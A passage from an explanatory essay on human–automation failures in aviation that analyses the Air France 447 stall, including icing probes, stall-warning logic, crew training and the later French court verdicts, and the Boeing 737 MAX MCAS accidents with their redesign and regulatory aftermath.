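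The quantity *c* includes only the extra harm that happens because operators are slower to notice a fault, or less able to take over, than they would have been with less automation. It excludes the harm from a fault that would have wrecked the plant under either design. Onnasch and her critics disagree about the size of *c*. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right that more automation does not worsen trained crews' performance in this way, *c* is close to zero and more automation is nearly always better. If it does worsen their performance and the accident is serious, *c* can be very large.

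The calculation also treats *p* and *c* as independent, but because of skill decay each failure may do more harm as failures become rarer. Suppose that engineers reduce failures from 1 in 1,000 cases to 1 in 10,000, but the operators lose so much skill that the extra loss from each failure rises from 100 units to 1,000. Over 10,000 cases, the expected extra loss from failures is 1,000 units both before the change (10 failures at 100 each) and after it (one failure at 1,000), so the improvement in reliability has not reduced it. Skill probably does not fade in such exact proportion, but even a smaller decline would cancel part of the gain.

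It is also difficult to know *p*. A company that wants to be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 101 needs about 300 cases in a row without one. For 1 in 10,001, it needs about 30,000. These figures assume that cases are independent and that future cases resemble past ones, assumptions that software updates and unusual weather can easily break. They also assume that the company notices every failure. When FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped working, its operators saw no alarms, just as they would have if nothing were wrong.

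## Air France 447: control handed back without warning

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who did not know that their alarms had stopped, the pilots of Air France flight 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected, because a loud alarm sounded. But no message on their screens gave the reason. Their Airbus A330 had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

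Search teams took almost two years to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and raise its recorders. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, used the recordings as the basis for its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Until 2:10 a.m. (UTC) the crew had little to do by hand. The autopilot held the height and heading, and the autothrust adjusted the engines. At about 2:02 the captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, went to rest, as crews normally do in turn on long flights, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 hours, was flying the aircraft and was also the captain's deputy. The one on the left, who had 6,547 hours, was monitoring. They were entering a belt of tropical storms near the equator, which worried the flying pilot. He had suggested several times that they climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm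 for the aircraft to go much higher.

### What a stall is, and what normally prevents one

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight upward angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle and with the square of the speed, so a slower aircraft needs a steeper angle to hold its height. Beyond a certain angle, however, lift falls, and the wing has *stalled*. This can happen even when the engines are running perfectly, as both of flight 447's were. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, which reduces the angle and increases speed but loses some height.

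Flight 447 slowed from about 275 knots to 185 in roughly a minute. Lift varies with the square of airspeed, so to fly level at 185 knots, the aircraft would have needed an angle of attack that gave about (275 ÷ 185)², or 2.2, times as much lift at the same speed. At high altitude, an aircraft has little room to increase that angle. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330's normal angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that set off the stall warning, a margin of about 40 knots.

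The *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, heights and angles in which an aircraft can fly safely. On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under *normal law*, the computers provide *envelope protection* by keeping the angle of attack below the stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

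The protection needs reliable speed readings, which come from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and reject any that differs too much from the other two. This works if one probe fails, but ice crystals can block several at once. Inside a storm cloud, the crystals can enter faster than the probes' heaters can melt them. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

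When the flight computers no longer have reliable airspeed readings, they switch to *alternate law*. On flight 447 the stick still raised and lowered the nose much as before, but it controlled roll more directly, and the protection that normally prevents a stall whatever the pilot does was gone. The pilots instead had a warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket, which could help only if they noticed it, believed it and knew how to respond.

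### The first 46 seconds

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the flying pilot said he had the controls. Within two seconds a gust had rolled the aircraft about 8 degrees to the right. He moved the stick from side to side, nearly to its limits, and pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. When the BEA later simulated the first 50 seconds with no pilot touching the stick, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

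He may have pulled back on the stick to regain height that the aircraft had not lost. The computers correct the measured altitude according to speed, so when the speed reading dropped suddenly, the altitude on his display fell by about 330 feet and the aircraft appeared to be descending.

Both pilots soon recognised that they had a speed problem. "We've lost the speeds," the monitoring pilot said, 11 seconds after the disconnection. Neither pilot called for Air France's procedure for lost speed readings. Under that procedure, the crew should switch off the automatic systems and set the nose angle and engine thrust to known values, which will keep an aircraft flying safely without any speed reading.

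The monitoring pilot read out messages from a central screen that lists faults and, for most of them, the actions to take. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust and the change to alternate law. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum. A computer check designed to detect events such as ice in several probes had triggered the change to alternate law, but the screen did not show that cause.

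At about 2:10:27 the monitoring pilot saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying pilot eased the nose down. By 2:10:49 the pitch was a little above 6 degrees, the roll was under control, and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The left-hand speed display had been correct since 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of false readings. The two men had nearly stabilised the aircraft, although it was still climbing and had lost about 50 knots.

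By then the monitoring pilot had gone back to looking for the fault. He switched the flying pilot's display to another source of speed data just as the original source was about to become reliable again, which prolonged the false reading on that side. Then he tried to call the captain.

### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, and neither pilot ever mentioned it. The flying pilot pushed the engines to full power and pulled the nose up. Pilots learn a similar response for low altitude, where the engines have power to spare, but in thin air the engines could not make up for the drag. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. In the BEA's view, only pushing the nose down could have brought it back into the flight envelope, and holding the nose up soon made recovery uncertain or even impossible.

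The captain came back at about 2:11:42, some 97 seconds after the disconnection. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Moments later the stall warning stopped, having sounded for 54 seconds.

The stall warning stopped because of a precaution against false alarms. The small sensors that measure the angle of attack need a good flow of air, so the designers programmed the computers to reject their readings whenever all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The stall was now deeper than ever, and the air was meeting the aircraft from so far below that the forward-facing speed probes registered very little of it. The measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and for that reason alone the computers rejected the angle readings and stopped the warning.

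About half a minute later, the flying pilot pushed the nose down. This reduced the angle of attack, which made the speed readings valid and restarted the stall warning. Pushing the nose down was correct, but a pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that it was a mistake. Nobody can know whether this pilot did. The warning started ten times in the last three minutes, twice as the stick moved nose-up, so the pattern was more confusing than consistently reversed.

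Ice had also cut short the first stall warnings. In the opening seconds, the flying pilot's pull on the stick raised the angle of attack enough to set off the alarm. But the alarm's threshold depends on speed, and when all three speed readings collapsed, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The pilots heard two fragments lasting little more than a second in total, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?" The warning should have sounded for several seconds longer.

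The flight director, a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display that shows how to steer to follow the path the computers have calculated, added to the difficulty. The bars vanish when the computers lose too much data and reappear automatically as soon as two speeds agree, unless the crew has switched them off. Flight 447's crew never switched them off. When the bars came back, they were set to hold a rate of climb, at first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400, and the crew did not remark on the change. When the continuous stall warning began, the horizontal bar was indicating slightly more nose-up. The BEA suggests that this may have strengthened the flying pilot's belief that the warning was irrelevant, though the recorders cannot show whether he was following the bars. If he was, he was showing the same automation bias that the DC-9 crew at Denver showed towards their false stall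 warning, but the guidance he was following was far worse.

He may also have thought they were flying too fast. The wind noise was loud, and the stalling aircraft was shaking in a way pilots had learned to associate with both high and low speed. An arrow beside his speed display probably indicated acceleration for a few seconds, but only because the reading had jumped back to its true value. Nearly a minute into the warning he said, "I have the impression we have speed," cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

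At 2:13:32 he said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Seconds later both pilots were moving their sticks at the same time. The aircraft struck the water intact at 2:14:28, with its nose still raised 16 degrees.

### Thirteen crews who came through

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which an A330 or the related A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Five airlines were involved, and four of the cases were Air France flights. These crews all landed safely, but they behaved more like flight 447's crew than that outcome might suggest.

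| | Flight 447 | 13 similar events |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected | Yes | All 13 |
| Crew applied the unreliable-speed procedure | No | No sign of it in any |
| Stall warning sounded | Yes | In 9 |
| Crew switched off the flight directors | No | No sign of it in any |
| Height | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell to the sea | Stayed within about 1,000 feet, apart from 5 deliberate descents |

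Four of the crews did not identify the problem as unreliable speed. In a wider set of 17 reports and statements, crews described the stall warning as surprising, and many thought it inconsistent. Some could not choose a procedure because there were so many alarms. Others were certain that their speed readings were wrong, so they saw no use in a procedure for "unreliable" speeds.

These crews got through safely because they kept the nose near its cruise angle or lowered it. They deliberately descended five times, once by 3,500 feet, each time after a stall warning. No airspeed reading stayed wrong continuously for more than three minutes and 20 seconds, and every crew got its autopilot back.

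A November 2003 event on a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM is closer to flight 447. The BEA considered it separately because it had no crew report. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. Stall warnings sounded several times. Each time, the crew pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes.

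These cases cannot show the chance of surviving such an event, because the BEA included only those for which it had enough data. But they help distinguish what was ordinary about flight 447's crew from what was unusual.

### Startle, training, displays and teamwork

The investigators thought another crew would largely have reacted in the same way for the first seconds. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, and an alarm at night, during a quiet cruise, would have surprised anyone. The flying pilot had also been anxious about the storms. The BEA attributed his first, excessive pull to startle and emotional shock, made worse by unfamiliar controls and a lack of practice at high altitude. The TAM pilots first reacted in almost the same way.

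Startle explains much less of what followed. The pilot flying kept pulling back on the sidestick, on and off, for minutes, and the investigators could not establish why. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty. They thought he might have been preoccupied with the roll or the speed problem, or too overloaded to notice what his hands were doing. He might also have been half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted before the alarm.

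Gaps in training help to explain why neither pilot at the controls followed a drill. All three of the flight's pilots had practised the unreliable-speed procedure in a simulator in the months before the accident. But the exercise took place below 10,000 feet and involved no fault messages, while flight 447's crew faced a long list of them. Air France pilots said the exercise caused little or no surprise because they expected it. The emergency version of the procedure applied when the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, a phrase that pilots tended to associate with hitting the ground.

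The pilots had even less experience of stalls. Pilots learned to recover from them in light aircraft at the start of their careers. All three had later trained on the Airbus A320, and that training covered the approach to a stall, but only at low altitude. Air France did not return to the subject when pilots moved to the A330 or in their regular refresher sessions. Simulators could not have taught them to recover from a full stall, because the manufacturer had no flight data with which to reproduce one. Bainbridge had warned that automation lets skills fade, but Airbus's training manual stated that envelope protection made it unnecessary to practise recovery from unusual attitudes, which was true only while the protection worked.

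But none of the 13 other crews climbed into a stall, and at least the four Air France crews had presumably had similar training. Poor training made the loss of control more likely but was not enough to cause it.

Much the same applies to the displays during the first 46 seconds, since other crews had the same uninformative messages and reappearing flight director bars. The comparison doesn't extend beyond that point, because none of those crews went so far outside the flight envelope that the stall warning cut out. The displays could have done most to prolong the accident after the stall, when all three pilots had to work out what was happening. The A330 did not show them the angle of attack directly. The two pilots at the controls had separate sidesticks, and in the dark neither could easily see how the other was moving his. The climb had also set off an altitude alert, which sounded for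 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning and may have made that warning harder to pick out.

Teamwork is the most likely explanation for what set this flight apart in the first minute. The captain had not said clearly, with both copilots present, which of them was in charge, and he had left no instructions for crossing the storms. His deputy, the flying pilot, was the less experienced of the two, and after the alarm the monitoring pilot in effect took the lead without either of them saying so. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb, and his instructions to descend began to correct it, but he gave no target altitude or nose angle and turned to the fault before the aircraft was stable. At 2:11:37 he took control, and the flying pilot took it back almost at once without saying so.

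These explanations are compatible because they fit different stages of the accident. Startle best explains the first pull, and poor coordination best explains the unfinished correction. Thin training and misleading displays help explain why nobody recognised the stall. The takeover failed when the crew tried to understand the situation. They noticed the disconnection immediately and could have pushed the nose down in a second or two, but they spent the time they had looking for a cause they did not need to know. The loss of speed readings alone needed to trigger the memorised part of the procedure, which includes setting the nose at 5 degrees, as what Bainbridge called an overlearned response.

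### What Airbus and the regulators knew beforehand

Ice in Pitot probes was a known problem. In 2001 the French regulator ordered airlines to replace one model of probe on the A330 after reports of false speeds. In September 2007 Airbus recommended, but did not require, that airlines replace another model with a newer one. A year later, after two Air Caraïbes A330s had lost their speed readings, the airline's head told the regulator that he was replacing the probes on all its A330s.

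The rules for testing probes covered very cold water droplets at altitudes up to 30,000 feet. Airbus's own stricter standard also included ice crystals, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet at 35,000 feet. A comparison in February 2009 found that the newer probe did better in ice, subject to the same limitation. New probes might therefore have made the failure less likely, but the evidence does not show that they would have saved flight 447.

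In December 2008 Airbus presented the European regulator, EASA, with 17 cases of blocked probes on its long-range aircraft since 2003. Nine had occurred that year, and Airbus could not explain the increase. It nevertheless classed the loss of speed readings as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to report each case. On 30 March 2009, two months before the accident, EASA wrote that the situation did not justify making replacement of the probes mandatory.

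Seventeen safe outcomes were weak evidence for that judgment. If each event had an independent 1 in 18 chance of ending in a crash, there would still be about a 38% chance of 17 events without one. The "major" classification was also based on the assumption that crews had trained for the procedure. But regulators did not consider an airline's own exercises when they certified an aircraft, and a joint European evaluation of the A330 in 2004 had found no need for special training in such failures. Airbus and EASA were relying on pilots to handle the failure safely, but nobody had tested whether they could do so at the altitude where the probes froze.

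The BEA addressed its 41 recommendations to regulators and other public authorities, not to Air France or Airbus. They covered training, simulators, cockpit design, certification, flight recorders, the relief of captains, oversight of airlines, and search and rescue. By July 2012 Air France had changed its equipment, maintenance and crew training, and EASA had begun work on certification and new rules. Specialists were also calling for training that really surprised pilots, and experimenters have since tested such training in simulators. The accident did not lead to major technical changes, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. If so, its main effect was probably on pilot training.

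### Who answered for the crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after accidents in highly automated systems, the nearest human often takes the moral and legal blame, even with little control over what went wrong. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the human protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. She used Three Mile Island and flight 447 as examples. The French courts gave their judgments after she published the idea, so they offer a test of it.

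The investigators' summary of the accident seems to support her, since five of the six events it lists concern what the pilots did or failed to do. However, the BEA states that it does not apportion blame, and its recommendations are about the system around the pilots. A chronological list of causes usually ends with the operators because they are the last people to act.

In April 2023 a Paris criminal court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. The court found that errors had been made but that nobody had shown a certain causal link between them and the crash, according to a Hungarian news report, *Ítéletet hoztak a 228 ember, köztük 5 magyar halálával járó Air France-katasztrófa* (24.hu, 2026). It did recognise the companies' civil liability (Dagouret, *Vol AF447*, 2026). The acquittal fits Elish's argument in one respect. When a pilot acts between a company's mistake and a crash,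 a prosecutor will find it hard to prove that the mistake caused the deaths, because a better response from the pilot might have prevented them. A company can then escape criminal liability without any court blaming the pilot.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and, according to 24.hu, held them solely and entirely responsible. It fined each the maximum of €225,000, which Reuters equates to a few minutes of either company's revenue. The court found that Air France had not trained its pilots for iced probes or informed them well enough. It also found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the probe failures were and had not done what was needed to inform airlines urgently. The Greek news report *Καταδίκη σε δεύτερο βαθμό των Air France και Airbus για την συντριβή* (thestival.gr) sets out these findings and adds that prosecutors had asked for an acquittal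 at the first trial.

Both companies deny the charges, and the investigators' findings partly support them. Airbus discussed unreliable airspeed readings at about ten airline conferences between 1998 and 2008, and at the last one it warned about startle and high-altitude stalls. EASA had reviewed the incidents and agreed with Airbus's classification. Air France had trained all three pilots in the procedure and made information about earlier incidents available to its crews. But the BEA found that this information had not led crews to treat blocked probes as a risk in cruise, and that the training exercise had not resembled the emergency the pilots faced.

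The conviction counts against any strong version of Elish's claim, in which the nearest human always ends up with the blame. A weaker version is still plausible, since the families needed 17 years and two trials to obtain a conviction that is still open to appeal. But flight 447 is an imperfect example of a person blamed for something beyond his control, because the flying pilot put a controllable aircraft into a stall by the way he moved the stick. The court's word "solely" is therefore hard to accept as a description of the physical causes. It makes more sense as a judgment about who had the time and knowledge to prevent the accident, because the pilots had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning began, while Airbus had received reports of blocked probes for years.

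Both companies said on the day of the verdict that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, where further argument was expected to focus on points of law. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that a third full trial might be needed if that court found fault with the verdict.

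## Boeing 737 MAX: automation the crew had to fight

The pilots of flight 447 stalled the aircraft themselves after the automation disconnected, whereas on two Boeing 737 MAX 8 flights, software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

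### What MCAS was for

The MAX is an update of an older airliner, with larger engine fans and reshaped engine casings. Boeing's tests showed that these changes tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high.

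MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Pilots normally climb and descend by moving the control column, which tilts hinged surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge. They change the angle of the whole stabiliser, or *trim* the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. To trim, they use switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor that moves the stabiliser. If the motor is off, they turn a wheel beside their knee by hand.

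The US National Transportation Safety Board described the software's logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019). MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but a high reading from one was enough. MCAS then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS acted again.

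This logic makes sense in a real approach to a stall, because MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it started once the angle of attack has fallen. But a sensor that reads 20 degrees too high keeps showing a high angle even when the nose points at the ground. Each time the pilot corrected the trim, he had only five seconds before MCAS could move it again.

### The flight before the accident

The Lion Air aircraft had been in service for less than three months when its captain's speed and altitude readings began to fail. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a used one from another 737. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the engineer did not have the recommended test equipment, used an alternative method, and recorded none of the readings. He later gave investigators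 photographs as evidence of the work, but one showed a time before the replacement sensor had arrived, and others were not of the accident aircraft.

The replacement sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one. On the next flight, to Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft lifted off, falsely warning of a stall. It shook until landing. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed back several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down.

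The captain then used two switches to cut power to the trim motor. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it again. He now knew which system was at fault, but not why, and the crew flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel. Press reports in 2019 credited an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat with pointing the crew to the switches, although the NTSB mentions only the captain's part. If the reports are right, the third pilot had the advantage of not having to fly, talk to controllers or read checklists.

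The maintenance log for the next crew listed disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the system that gives the controls their feel, but it did not mention the shaking column or the switches. According to KNKT, engineers in Jakarta flushed an air-pressure unit, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. Neither job could have fixed the angle sensor. After the accident, Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. Part of the reason is that the second crew did not know how the first had solved the problem.

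### Lion Air 610

The captain of flight 610 had 6,028 flying hours and his copilot 5,174, most of them on 737s. The captain's control column started shaking as the nose lifted off the runway. Within a minute the copilot had called out a take-off configuration warning and disagreements in the speed and altitude readings, and he asked a controller what altitude the radar showed.

About a minute after take-off, the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the copilot did not respond. When the captain later asked for the written checklist, the copilot could not find it at first and did not begin reading it until three minutes and 40 seconds after the first request. The checklist dealt with a real symptom but would not have stopped the stabiliser.

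MCAS first acted nearly two minutes into the flight, when the flaps had fully retracted. It ran for ten seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where a lower number means more nose-down. Eight seconds after it began, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS could not work with the flaps out, though he probably did not know this. Just under three minutes later the flaps were fully retracted again, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS restarted within a second.

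For the next five minutes the captain countered MCAS each time it acted and kept the stabiliser at a workable setting, while the copilot read the checklist and answered the controllers, who gave them half a dozen heading changes. The captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an airline engineer who was on board. Nobody realised that the switches would have ended the need for constant trimming.

At 23:30:48 UTC the captain asked the copilot to take over. KNKT's account of the exchange includes no explanation from the captain of how much he had been trimming. In the next minute MCAS ran four times and reduced the stabiliser setting by about 5.7 units, while the copilot's brief presses of the trim switch restored only about 0.6. The force the copilot was applying to the column rose from 65 to 93 pounds. He said the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller about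 altitude, answered that it was OK. The recorders stopped about 20 seconds later.

The handover from the captain to the copilot failed for the reason Bainbridge gave for failed takeovers from machines. The captain had learned how much correction the aircraft needed by flying it. The copilot had spent those minutes on the checklist and radio, so he had to learn this in a few seconds.

### What pilots had been told

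Boeing had not described MCAS in the manuals that the Lion Air pilots used, and Euronews (2019) reports that pilots had never been told how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned. Boeing reasoned that they did not need to know about MCAS itself because a memorised procedure covers runaway trim, a known failure in which the stabiliser moves on its own. In that procedure, the pilot holds the column firmly, disengages the autopilot and autothrottle, cuts the power to the trim motor and trims by hand.

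MCAS did not look much like the runaway trim that pilots had learned about. It stopped after nine or ten seconds, or as soon as the pilot touched the trim switch, and then paused. Pilots were also used to some movement of the trim wheel, because an automatic system on earlier 737s trimmed from time to time in normal flight. They therefore had to recognise a repeated movement as a failure while the column was shaking and their instruments disagreed.

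On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. It described the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle reading could cause, and instructed pilots to use the runaway procedure and then leave the switches off for the rest of the flight. According to its records, Ethiopian Airlines added the directive to its flight manual the next day. The crew of flight 302 therefore had a description of the failure that the Lion Air crews did not have.

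### Ethiopian 302

The captain of flight 302 was 29 years old and had 8,122 flying hours, but only 103 on the MAX. His 25-year-old copilot had 361 hours in total. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs their flight from the recorders.

Shortly after lift-off, the left angle sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's column began to shake. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the third time it stayed on for about half a minute. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot was using the same false data. It lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that the computers had set far too high, and then disconnected.

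The flaps finished retracting at 05:40:00 UTC, and the sequence that followed left little time for thought.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS runs for nine seconds | 2.1 units, down from 4.6 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS runs again, and captain trims against it for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew cuts power to the trim motor | 2.3 |
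| 05:41:47 | Copilot offers to try trimming by hand, then reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Brief electric trim shows that the power is back on | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS runs for five seconds | 1.0 |

The copilot suggested the right switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first acted. The crew used them, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS sent another command at 05:40:43. Boeing had expected a crew to take this step, but the stabiliser was still far from its position of 4.6 units before MCAS acted. The pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. The US and Indonesian rules for testing normal handling allow 75 pounds for a short time with two hands, and 10 pounds over a long period.

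The pilots were supposed to relieve this force with the hand wheel, which moves the stabiliser through cables and a long screw. Air pressing on the stabiliser makes the screw harder to turn, and the load grows with the square of the speed. The aircraft was flying at about 267 knots when MCAS first acted and at about 367 knots by the end of the period when the electric trim was switched off. At the same angles, that increase in speed multiplies the load by about (367 ÷ 267)², or 1.9. Pulling on the column added to the load. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would have dropped while the aircraft was close to the ground.

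The captain also needed the copilot's help on the column. EAIB notes that the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did, so the aircraft began to lose height whenever the copilot let go to turn the trim wheel.

The aircraft also flew too fast because its engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The overspeed warning sounded from 05:41:21 until the end. The autothrottle would normally have reduced the power, but a computer that was receiving two different airspeeds stopped sending it valid commands. The pilots received no alert about this, and the only sign was a small display that kept showing "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". They never reduced the power themselves, although each of them called out the speed.

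At 05:43:04 the captain said that both of them pulling was not enough, then said, "Put them up." The recorder picked up a click like that of the switches going back to normal. The crew made two short nose-up trims, which moved the stabiliser only slightly, and five seconds later MCAS acted for the last time. The aircraft hit the ground at about 500 knots.

Holding the electric trim switch longer before cutting power to the trim motor might have saved the crew, and a note in the FAA's directive mentioned this option. At the rates recorded on the two accident flights, returning the stabiliser from 2.3 to 4.6 units would have taken roughly 13 to 23 seconds. MCAS could not act while a pilot held the switch. But the pilot had to know to do this before cutting the power, because the hand wheel might not move afterwards.

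### The assumed pilot

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must assess how serious each possible failure would be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning that it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. This was below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), a higher rating would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed serious problems in the design.

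The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without unusual skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately, and follow the memorised procedure if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The captain of Ethiopian 302 was already pulling on the column, but he did not use the trim switches until 14 seconds after MCAS started. MCAS moved that aircraft's stabiliser at a rate that would shift it about 0.8 units in three seconds and about 2.2 in eight.

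The three seconds explain only part of the error. KNKT reports that in Boeing's simulator tests, MCAS ran to its limit and beyond before the pilots responded, but they could still recover with the column alone. However, Boeing had fed the stabiliser movement directly into the simulator without simulating the false sensor reading that might cause it, so the pilots faced none of the false reading's other effects. The comparison below draws on NTSB and the two accident reports.

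| | Boeing's simulator tests | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser moved nose-down by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False stall warning shook the column | Not simulated | Whole flight | Most of the flight | Nearly the whole flight |
| Speed and altitude readings disagreed | Not simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some of the other alerts | Not simulated | Control-feel light | Take-off configuration, low airspeed, bank angle, control feel | Master caution, anti-ice, "don't sink", overspeed |

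A single bad sensor caused all the early alerts, but nothing in the cockpit showed the crew that the alerts had a common source. The shaking column suggested a stall, and the disagreeing speeds suggested using the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Only the trim movement indicated that the crew should use the switches, and it began after the other alerts had drawn their attention. As at Three Mile Island, the extra alarms increased the crew's work and gave them little information.

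The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and other manufacturers to reassess their own aircraft, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure. It also asked for better ways to test assumptions about pilots and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the pilots in both accidents had responded differently from what Boeing and the FAA expected, according to AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

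### The redesign and the 2020 law

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second accident. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both angle sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counteract with the column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required MAX pilots to train for these failures in a simulator.

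Comparing the sensors removes most of the danger from a single fault. If each sensor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high on a given flight, and the two failed independently, both would do so on only 1 flight in 10 billion. But sensors can fail together, as when ice blocked several of flight 447's speed probes at once, so the limits on repeated activation and stabiliser movement are valuable too. A crew with one bad sensor may still face a shaking column and disagreeing instruments, but won't also have to counter the stabiliser's movements.

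In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require manufacturers to consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. It also required airliners certified after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. Two further versions of the MAX had not been certified by then, and Congress exempted them but ordered other improvements, including a way for pilots to stop a false stall warning.

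In August 2024 the FAA published a revised rule on safety assessments for large aircraft. Neither the Act nor the rule sets a number of seconds for pilots to respond. Leaving it open is sensible because the right number varies with what else is happening in the cockpit, but the reform then depends on how well manufacturers test their assumptions with ordinary crews.

### How much the crews contributed

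In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors and examined the pilots' training as well as Boeing's design. The copilot's records included repeated remarks about situation awareness and a 2016 note that he had difficulty flying the aircraft by hand. An instructor wrote in 2017 that the captain's teamwork needed to improve. But both pilots had passed their most recent checks, so the airline and regulator considered them fit to handle the failures that Boeing expected pilots to handle.

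The Ethiopian report caused an open dispute. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the report's probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and an activation described as "unrecoverable". The NTSB had commented on the draft, but the Ethiopian bureau left those comments out of the final report, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). It said the report paid too little attention to human performance, and later raised further objections (NTSB, 2023). French investigators, who had helped to read the recorders, also questioned the findings, according to Key.Aero.

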